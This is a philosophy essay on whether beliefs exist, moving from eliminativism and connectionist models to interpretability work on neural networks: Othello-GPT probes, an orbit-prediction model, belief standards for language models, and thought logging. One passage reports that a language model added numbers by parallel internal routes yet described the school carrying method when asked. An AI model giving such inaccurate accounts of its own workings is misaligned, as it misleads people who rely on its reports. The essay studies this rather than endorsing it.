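Churchland rejected the first step because it assumes a theory of meaning that depends on beliefs. He borrowed a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that a vital spirit distinguished the living from the dead. One of them might have told a sceptic that, without one, the sceptic would be dead and his words would be mere noise. The argument about belief has the same flaw as this one, but it does show that eliminativists need another account of what people do when they assert something.

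Churchland had no theory to replace folk psychology, only sketches of what one might look like. In one, neuroscientists describe a person's state as a set of solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, and each sentence she asserts is a one-dimensional projection of one of these shapes, like a shadow on a wall. In another, people wear artificial links between their brains, modelled on the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of a brain. He estimated that this bundle carries more than 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English, and he imagined that people with such links might give up language. He admitted that these stories lacked "actual substance". Chemists had a better theory when they abandoned alchemy. Until neuroscience has a better theory of behaviour, Churchland's argument shows only that beliefs might be eliminated, not that they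 probably will be.

### Beliefs that stay idle

Even if folk psychology is a bad theory, beliefs could exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, note that when Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's badly mistaken theory of the planets, he didn't show that there were no planets. Chemists, however, concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. The difference seems to be whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to what the old one described. Ramsey and colleagues concede that this is a judgment call, so they look for a feature that is essential to beliefs and that a plausible theory of the brain might leave out.

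Ramsey, Stich and Garon use the term "propositional modularity" for folk psychology's treatment of beliefs as functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause actions and other beliefs. Beliefs are functionally discrete if each can be gained, lost or have effects independently of the others. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

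If beliefs are discrete, one can also cause a conclusion or action while another plays no part. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief or both could have caused this conclusion, and Ramsey and colleagues think people ordinarily assume there is a fact about which did. Davidson made the same assumption when he said Maria might have left the party because of the boring guest and not the bus.

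Many older models of memory satisfy this assumption. In one type, each proposition has its own node in a network of labelled links, so a researcher can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest. She can also check whether a particular memory search reached that node.

### Sixteen propositions, and then a seventeenth

Ramsey and colleagues then built a model that seemed to have no such parts. It was a connectionist network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Each unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and adds a constant called its bias. A function *f* usually then squeezes the total into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1:

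activation = *f*(*w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*)

Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases, or 73 parameters. The input was a string of 16 ones and zeros. The first eight stood for an animal and the last eight for what it has.

| Proposition | Animal | What it has | Correct answer |
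|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | False |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

The training set contained ten true propositions and six false ones. Back propagation, a standard learning procedure, adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified some new propositions correctly, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales".

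Many of Network A's weights and biases contribute to every answer, and each helps to store information about many propositions, so no separate part of the network records that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one proposition helped to cause a particular answer.

They trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". In the older kind of model, this would add one new node. Here the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences on its own represented the seventeenth proposition. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks trained from different random weights can differ greatly even when they learn exactly the same propositions. A better test would be to continue training Network A on the extra proposition and see what changed.

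They also argued that networks which store "dogs have fur" share nothing that a scientist could describe in terms of weights and units. People who believe that dogs have fur would then be a mixed collection, like the samples of jade in Kim's example, and not a scientific kind. But Block's answer to Kim applies here too. The networks might share something at a level above their weights, as metal and wooden pegs share a shape.

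Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if the best models of human memory are networks like Network A, there are no beliefs. They didn't claim that the brain works like Network A, which they called a tiny toy. The networks have to be models of thinking itself, because if they only showed how neurons implement a system with separate beliefs, there would be no conflict with folk psychology. Objections that such networks couldn't hold thousands of propositions, or couldn't learn a single fact as quickly as Henry learns where his keys are, don't refute the thesis. If those objections are right, the brain isn't such a network, and the thesis's condition isn't met.

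### Looking for the beliefs in the network

Some critics looked for beliefs in the network's activity instead of its weights. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in four-dimensional space, and every other proposition has its own point. If propositions about dogs produced points close together, an observer could describe the network by its groupings even though the weights looked disordered. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that the numbers in such networks stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. In his example, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar have a family resemblance but aren't identical.

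Ramsey and colleagues answered that a pattern of activity lasts only while the network is processing a question. People go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials even while they sleep, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. A belief could instead be a lasting disposition to produce a pattern. Ramsey and colleagues objected that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one cannot be causally active while the others are inactive. Groupings of activity patterns are therefore better candidates for passing thoughts than for standing beliefs.

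Andy Clark suggested a way to tell which beliefs caused an action without finding a separate inner part for each belief. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich explains it with someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she hadn't believed there was a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur, so the first belief was a cause and the second was not. Stich objects that this test fails for Clouseau. Even if only his belief about the train led him to suspect the butler, without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

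This is a good objection to Clark's test as it stands, but backup causes are a problem for theories of causation in general, not only in networks. It also isn't clear that Clouseau's situation ever arises in Network A, which answers one question in a single pass from input to output and never draws a conclusion from two stored propositions while a third is available as a backup. A network that could reason as Clouseau does would need a further process for retrieving and combining what it had stored, and that process might show which belief it had used.

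Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel built a network in which interventions could pick out separate contributions. According to Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, one can add or delete a single representation in their network even though its storage is distributed. Critics can ask whether the parts of such a network that act separately are the distributed ones.

A simpler example shows that overlapping storage and separate action are compatible. Let A be 1 if the short corridor is blocked and 0 if it is open, and let B be the same for the long corridor. Instead of storing A and B, an eccentric engineer has the map robot store their sum and their difference:

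*u* = A + B

*v* = A − B

Each memory cell combines information about both corridors. The planner computes (*u* + *v*)/2 to get A, the value for the short corridor, and (*u* − *v*)/2 to get B, the value for the long one. If both are blocked, *u* is 2 and *v* is 0. To make the robot forget only that the short corridor is blocked, the engineer subtracts 1 from both cells. She can also test whether the robot's knowledge about the long corridor affects a decision about the short one by changing B from 1 to 0. Both cells change to 1, but (*u* + *v*)/2 stays the same and so does the decision. The decision therefore depended on what the robot knew about the short corridor and not on what it knew about the long one, although the robot used both cells.

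So Ramsey and colleagues can't infer from overlapping storage alone that there are no separate causes. They conceded that a hidden code like this would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show it was likely, not merely possible. The engineer chose a code that was easy to undo, and training might not produce anything so tidy. Researchers now investigate whether it does in networks far larger than Network A.

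### What ordinary speakers are committed to

Even if no such code existed, beliefs would be in doubt only if folk psychology required separate inner causes. Dennett denied that it does, because he took beliefs to be patterns in behaviour. *In defence of folk psychology* (Jackson and Pettit 1990) calls it a purely functional theory, concerned with what states do and not with what they are like inside. Jackson and Pettit agree that the theory could be radically mistaken about something, as it is about the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs. But they think the evidence that people satisfy it is especially strong.

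Egan's position is closer to that of Ramsey and colleagues. She accepts that people treat beliefs as inner states that cause actions, and more or less accepts that they treat them as discrete, but she denies that they have any view about how the brain realises such states. Her evidence is partly that children understand belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven. They can explain why a friend looked in the wrong cupboard, but nothing suggests that they have opinions about whether each belief has its own part of the brain. Their explanations would work equally well if beliefs were made of "soulstuff".

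Egan holds that only a fantastic discovery, such as that Martians control most human bodies by radio, would show that people have no beliefs. She compares the Martian case to that of a killer acting under hypnosis. A court would be more likely to blame the hypnotist, because the killer's own beliefs and desires didn't cause his action.

Children's ignorance of the brain doesn't fully settle the matter, because what people say can require more than they realise. A child who says that a toy is magnetic knows nothing about electrons, but her claim is false if the toy sticks only because of glue. Similarly, the claim that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel requires some difference in him between the two cases. Egan can accept this, and the robot with its sum and difference shows that what distinguishes the cases need not be a separate part. If no difference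 could be found at any level of description, however, her defence would save beliefs in general but not the claim that one particular belief produced the action while another played no part.

Martin Davies drew a stronger requirement from common sense. Someone who understands "bachelor" can infer that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that he is a bachelor, and can infer the same about Elmer. Davies thought that the person has the concept only if a single inner mechanism is responsible for both inferences. Smolensky's patterns for coffee vary with the context, so a mind built that way would have no concepts by this standard, and therefore no beliefs. Egan answers that common sense requires only a shared ability. This seems right, since a teacher checks whether a pupil understands the word by asking for more examples, not by inquiring about mechanisms.

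### Wrong about one's own reasons

People talk as though beliefs were causes. A spectator may say that an athlete kept going because she believed she was the best in her sport. Egan cites attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour, as evidence that people mean such explanations causally. But this research records what people take to be causes, and they could be wrong.

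Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in the 1970s that people often don't know why they acted as they did and offer a plausible guess instead. Experiments on "choice blindness" raise a similar doubt. Researchers secretly swap the thing a person chose for one she rejected, then ask her to explain her choice. If she gives reasons for choosing the one she rejected, her explanation can't be an accurate report of what led to her choice.

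Such results leave open whether the beliefs people cite also cause their behavior. Suppose a host seats guests at random in a cool room or a warm one. Guests in the warm room leave earlier on average, but all of them say they left to catch the last bus. The temperature evidently made a difference that they failed to mention, but their beliefs about the bus may have mattered too. The host could test this by telling half the guests in each room that the bus now leaves at eleven. If those guests stayed longer, both the belief and the temperature would be causes. We also can't tell from an average which particular guests left earlier because of the heat.

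The person who defends a choice she didn't make poses a different problem, because nothing in her original choice corresponds to her explanation. She may still be sincere about what she believes now. Her mistake is naturally described as *believing* that she chose this option, so the experiment is awkward evidence for anyone who denies that there are beliefs. It is better evidence against relying on people's confidence about which of their reasons moved them. Clouseau may be guessing even when he insists that it was the train. This weakens one motive for thinking there must always be a definite answer about which reason moved someone, but it doesn't show that there never is one.

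### When a mistaken theory still refers to something

Stich later lost confidence in the inference that if folk psychology is false, there are no beliefs. The inference depends on how words refer. On one theory, "belief" refers to whatever fits nearly everything folk psychology says about beliefs. A moderate number of mistakes in folk psychology would then mean that there are no beliefs, but the same standard would rule out most of what science describes, since every theory probably contains some errors. On another theory, which Lycan favours, "belief" refers to some real kind of inner state, whatever it turns out to be like. People could then be wrong about almost every feature of beliefs and still have them, but by the same reasoning phlogiston might exist too, as the gas we now call oxygen.

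In the paper with Ramsey and Garon, Stich had assumed that the correct theory of reference lay somewhere in between. He later concluded that no theory of reference is correct for cases like this, and therefore that "there are no beliefs" is very likely neither true nor false. This damages the argument from networks. Discovering that memory is distributed would tell us a great deal about people, but we might still have to decide, rather than discover, whether to keep calling some of their states "beliefs".

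Some recent eliminativists make a more limited proposal. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, distinguishes Churchland's radical version from a conservative one, on which scientists should divide belief into several more precise kinds of state and stop using the general term, while everyone else keeps using it. Moore thinks this is premature because nobody has yet fully developed the replacements. Developmental psychologists also still use something like the concept of belief to explain what infants understand about other people. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, thinks it increasingly clear that folk categories won't correspond neatly to how the brain is organised, but regards elimination as only one possible response.

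### Keeping the talk without the inner items

One alternative is mental fictionalism, which Adam Toon and others defend. Fictionalists compare talk about beliefs to talk about characters in a story. It is correct to say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, though he never existed. Similarly, it could be correct and useful to say that Maria has a belief "at the back of her mind", though there is no inner place that contains a belief.

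Fictionalism explains how people can speak easily of inner items without knowing anything about brains, but it is less clear how it explains their success in predicting one another. People manage to catch buses with friends by guessing what those friends believe, whereas reading about Holmes doesn't help anyone catch a real burglar. The fictionalist needs to add that the story follows some pattern in what people do, which brings her view close to Dennett's. She also has to say what it is to treat something as a fiction, since pretending that *p* looks like another propositional attitude. She might answer that no pretence is necessary, just as people say that the sun rises without pretending that it moves.

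Krzysztof Poslajko has recently defended another form of anti-realism about belief. An anti-realist can accept that everyday ascriptions such as "Maria believes the last bus leaves at ten" are true in the ordinary sense, and deny only that belief is a kind that a science of the mind should recognise. It may then be hard to tell her apart from a realist with modest expectations. But if scientists found that everyone with Maria's belief shared a state that explained their behaviour, the anti-realist would have to give up her view, while the realist would have expected the finding.

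Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki point out that ascriptions regulate behaviour as well as describe it. If Maria tells her friends that she believes the last bus leaves at ten, they will expect her to act accordingly. If she orders another drink at five to ten, someone will object, and she will have to explain herself, change her mind or leave at once. Children learn to meet such expectations long before they can describe them. People may therefore be easy to predict partly because they have trained one another to be, which would explain why folk psychology succeeds even if it matched nothing in particular in the brain.

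The regulative view is a plausible part of the explanation for people. It also helps with Clouseau, who may settle what his reason was by committing himself to it when a colleague asks. But something in Maria still has to register the objection and get her out of the chair, so the view doesn't remove the need for a mechanism. It also can't explain every successful ascription. The circuit robot has never heard what the office staff say about it and couldn't try to conform to it, yet they predict its turns correctly by saying it knows the short corridor is blocked.

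## Searching for inner counterparts of belief in artificial neural networks

The engineers of the delivery robots knew what was inside them because they had put it there, but nobody writes the contents of a trained neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until its outputs are good, and researchers then have to work out what the weights do. They have an advantage over people who study brains, because they can record every number in the network, change any of them and run the same input again. This lets them test whether a description such as "it knows where the pieces are" has a counterpart inside the network.

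### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A probe is a small, separate program that tries to read a fact off a network's internal activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a game-playing network keeps track of whether a certain square is occupied. They run it on thousands of games, record the activations *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on in one layer, and note each time whether the square really was occupied. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

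score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

The researchers adjust the probe's weights, but not the network's, until the score is positive when the square is occupied and negative when it is empty. Then they test the probe on new games, and if it is usually right, the layer carries information about the square.

The network may not use that information. On days when the short corridor is blocked, the map robot travels further and its battery runs lower. A probe that read only the battery's voltage could predict fairly well whether the corridor was blocked, but the planner doesn't use the voltage, and draining the battery a little wouldn't make the robot turn right. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself. If a network stored only a list of moves, a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from the list.

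An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probe detects. Researchers change the network's activity so that the probe gives a different result, let the network finish its calculation, and see whether its output changes to match. The false-memory experiment did something similar in mice.

### A board decoded from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show a disc's current colour.

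Their network, Othello-GPT, was a small version of the kind behind language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Its "words" were the 60 squares on which players can place discs, and its training texts were 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data didn't include the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

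Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20% at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network, their error rates were about 26%, so they weren't just reconstructing the board by themselves. Training had put information about the board into the network in a form that these probes could decode.

The researchers then edited the board. They chose a position, a square and a new state for that square, and changed the network's activations in small steps:

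new activations = old activations − *α* × gradient of the probe's error

Here *α* is the size of the step, and the gradient shows which changes would bring the probe's reading closer to the edited board. They had to repeat this at several successive layers, because later layers partly undid the change using information from the real moves. On 1,000 positions that could arise in play, the network then made an average of 0.12 mistakes in predicting which moves were legal on the edited board, compared with 2.68 if its predictions hadn't changed. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 mistakes, compared with 2.59.

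The impossible positions are the best evidence of a stored state, because the network's predictions for them were almost always right, and a table of past games would have no row for a board that no game can reach. Like the mark in the map robot, the pattern of activity carries information about something outside the network and helps determine what the network does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a network with an internal model of an external state. But the board is represented in the network's activity, not its weights, so the representation is more like a passing thought than a standing belief.

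A year later, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network represented the board more simply than it had seemed to. It encoded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next, so a single linear probe can't detect black discs on both players' turns. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked, and the researchers could control the network's predictions by adding simple patterns to its activity.

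Ramsey, Stich and Garon had conceded that a hidden code of this sort would undermine their argument from distributed storage, and here training produced one without anyone designing it. The code also supports Clancey's warning. An observer would naturally say that the network knows a certain disc is black, but its code is indexical, like Pengi's label for the bee that is chasing it. The network does have an inner counterpart to the belief, but it divides up the board differently than the observer assumed.

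In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and found that they learned very similar features of the Othello board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples. This makes it less likely that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was an accident of its training, though similar features don't by themselves show that each network uses them.

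Other researchers studied how the network works out its moves. Nanda and colleagues saw hints of several separate circuits for predicting legal moves late in the game. In 2024, jylin04 and colleagues went further and described the network's calculations as "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the game. One heuristic might cover only one corner of the board and apply only when two particular squares have discs of different colours. The network could still use many such rules to maintain a stored board, just as a clerk can keep a ledger by following hundreds of special-purpose rules. The finding counts against the idea that the network contains a single general statement of the rules of Othello, but the probes had never shown that it did.

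### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity.

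They trained it on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Then they trained it further on examples of the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network predicted forces badly. When the researchers used software to find the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)). A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

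The test put the network at a disadvantage in two ways. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every planet followed an ellipse and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict its path. Also, the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly does, so the force can't be worked out from the path alone. But the way the pull changes with distance can be worked out from the path, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

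An observer who watched only the orbits could have predicted the network's outputs by assuming that it knew Newton's law. That description would have captured a real pattern in the network's behaviour, but it failed when the task changed, and nothing in these results suggests that the law had an inner counterpart. Modus ponens can be built into a system without being represented in it, but the law of gravity probably was not built into this network in that way, since it should then have helped the network predict the forces. Other architectures may do better. Vafa and colleagues cite a network that recovered the law of gravity after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why Vafa and colleagues' own network failed.

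Vafa and colleagues also tested networks that had learned Othello. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained each network further on a few labelled games, and checked which labels it predicted for other games. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two games that had reached the same board by different moves, and often different labels to games that had reached different boards. They scored each tendency from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

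| Othello network (transformer) | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on games | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on games | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict legal moves did not make the network better at treating the same board alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. One reason seems to be that networks grouped together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the incorrect boards they produced often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

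The two tests measure different things, so this result need not contradict the earlier experiments. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe can't show which of several decodable states a network uses. The interventions of Li and colleagues can show this, but only for predicting moves. A network could use its record of the board for that one task and use little of it when learning another. The record would then have a narrower role than the mark in the map robot, but a wider one than the charge in the circuit robot.

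*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have largely come to define a "world model" as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. This definition settles some disputes, but it doesn't require the network to use the representation, so a network could have a world model without anything like a belief. The *MetaOthello* experiments vary the rules so that the same moves lead to different boards, which helps separate a record of the board from a record of the moves.

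### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting an internal state of a language model as a belief. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They look for a way that a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to produce its output.

1. Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France, the marks should mostly be right.
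2. Coherence: the marks should be consistent and should survive rephrasing. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. The marks should also extend to combinations of sentences with "and" or "or".
3. Uniformity: the same way of reading the marks should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. Use: the marks should guide the output in the way that beliefs would.

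Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. A probe might instead detect whether a sentence is easy to verify online, or whether most Westerners believe it. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes from an earlier study that were more than 80% accurate on common facts but had been trained on sentences without negations. When they tested the probes on negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences, so the probes were evidently detecting something other than truth.

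Coherence alone fails for a similar reason, since the claims that most Westerners believe are also roughly consistent. There is also some weak evidence against uniformity, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activity separating true sentences from false ones could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They also tested use by altering the activity that seemed to mark truth and checking whether the model's answers about truth and falsity got worse. This is a good test when a model's task is to judge sentences, but use is harder to test in general, because a model trying to tell the truth and one trying to deceive would both do better with true beliefs but would produce different text.

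Othello-GPT does well on accuracy and, for legal moves, on use. Coherence barely applies to it, because its code, like the map robot's list, has no obvious way to express "or". Coherence therefore requires something close to the logical structure that Fodor expected thoughts to have, and the Othello results don't show such structure.

A model that failed the conditions might still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. They adopted their conditions partly because researchers can easily examine the internals of language models, whereas the models' behaviour provided little evidence about belief. For example, models couldn't collect on bets and did no long-term planning. People now give language models long tasks involving other software, so the models' behaviour offers more evidence than it did in 2024.

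### A log of what a system thinks

The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to look for whole propositional attitudes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes "thought logging", in which one program would keep a running record of another's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

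Finding concepts isn't enough to identify a system's beliefs. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be one the system treats as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

Chalmers assesses existing methods by two principles from philosophical theories of content. Probes rely on the information principle, under which what a state represents depends on what it correlates with. Interventions rely on the use principle, under which it depends on what the state goes on to do. In one intervention, researchers located the layers of a language model that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then adjusted the model so that it answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone who believed the tower was there would.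 However, it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

The researchers altered the weights, which persist between conversations, as a standing belief does. But the effects depended on whether the sentence began with the Eiffel Tower or with Rome, so it would be generous to call what they changed the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A collection of dispositions tied to particular phrases fits the result at least as well.

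Other work comes closer to finding Fodor's sentences. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained separate probes for names and countries, and another that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can detect, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. According to Chalmers, the method works because when two concepts belong together, the model gives them a shared value in one part of its activity. This is evidence that the model's representations have parts, at least while it is processing a text. The method is still far from producing an open-ended log.

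Chalmers doesn't think his programme needs a language of thought. He suggests that the log could record "generalised" attitudes, including maps and even a thermostat's record of the temperature. This avoids disputes about whether machines have minds, but it also lowers the standard for what counts as an attitude. The charge in the circuit robot could count, and the log would not show whether the robot had a belief in the sense that people do. Cases such as Twin Earth create another difficulty, since two identical programs in different surroundings might need different logs. Chalmers proposes including facts about the surroundings where possible and using narrow content elsewhere, for example by writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

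### Ascribing attitudes without looking inside

According to interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Interpretationists therefore don't need a record of the system's internal states to attribute these attitudes to it. The view is close to Dennett's and allows very simple creatures to have attitudes.

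An interpretationist could say that the Othello network knew where the discs were even before anyone built a probe. Finding a representation of the board inside the network helped explain how it predicted moves, and gave people a reason to expect that description to keep working in new games. But on the interpretationist's view, a network without such a representation could have had the same knowledge if it behaved equally well.

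The orbit network is harder for her. Newton's law explains its predictions of orbits well, but if she also counts its answers about force, the law explains those badly. She can fairly reply that those answers came from a network with new training, so she was never wrong about the original one. But ascribing Kepler's ellipses would have explained the orbits equally well, so the original behaviour gave her no reason to choose Newton's law.

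In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein combine the two approaches, asking both whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including informational and causal ones, which supports the claim that some of the models' states are about things. They treat dispositions as a separate question because a state could be about something without guiding action as a belief does.

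### Adding by one method and describing another

Language models can also answer questions about how they do things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic found that one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, used parallel routes to add two numbers. Yet when asked how it had reached its answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the units, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

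Parallel routes could add two numbers without carrying. For 36 + 59, one route might estimate that the answer is between 88 and 97, while another finds that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Only 95 fits both. As *Language model mysteries revealed* points out, the researchers' methods capture only part of what happens in a model, so there may be other routes too.

"It knows what 36 and 59 make" is a good description of the model, and inner processes produce the answer. But the model's explanation, that it carried the one, describes none of the routes that the researchers found. Treating that explanation as an account of how the model adds repeats the mistake of the engineer who assumes that an expert's stated rules are the ones in his head, except that here researchers have examined the inner processes. The explanation also resembles those that people give in experiments on choice blindness. The model presumably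 learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add in some other way. So its explanation is evidence of what it tends to say about arithmetic, but not of a stored rule that it follows when adding.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In more recent work at Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for the internal states that do feed into such reports. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words a pattern of activity tends to make a model say, immediately or later.

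To build the lens, they measured how a small change in the activity of one layer affects the activity of the last layer, and averaged this over many positions in a thousand texts. The average is a table of numbers, *J*. If *h* is the activity at some moment and *W* is the model's own final step, which turns activity into a score for each word, then, leaving out a step that rescales the numbers,

word scores = *W* *J* *h*

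The reading consists of the highest-scoring words. Averaging over many texts is meant to pick out what the model is generally ready to write about, rather than what it is about to write in one particular text.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

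Some link of this kind was expected, because the researchers built the lens from effects on words, so a further test is more informative. They divided the model's whole pattern for a concept into the part that the lens picks out, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%, and in none when the researchers also prevented the small part from changing. So a small, identifiable part of the activity determined what the model reported.

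The lens also finds concepts that don't appear in the output. When researchers told the model to work out 3<sup>2</sup> − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the reading contained "nine" at one layer and "seven" at later ones. But much of what the model uses doesn't appear in the reading. Given a passage that called for an adjective next, the model supplied "unacceptable", but "adjective" appeared in the reading only when the researchers asked what part of speech came next. The model's answers depended on the grammar in both cases, but it was ready to name the part of speech only in the second. The model in the addition study may likewise have used its routes for addition without being ready to name them, which would explain why they had so little influence on its account of its method. That study used a different model, however, and could not test this.

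Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an openly available model. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues regard it as an approximate and incomplete guide.

These experiments are evidence for inner states with particular contents and effects, which a pattern in behaviour doesn't require, but they are not yet evidence for inner beliefs. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence about the painting, "orange" ranked first in the reading at several layers. This doesn't show that the model believed anything about oranges, because the reading doesn't distinguish a concept that belongs to a belief from one that belongs to a supposition, a goal or an instruction to think about fruit.
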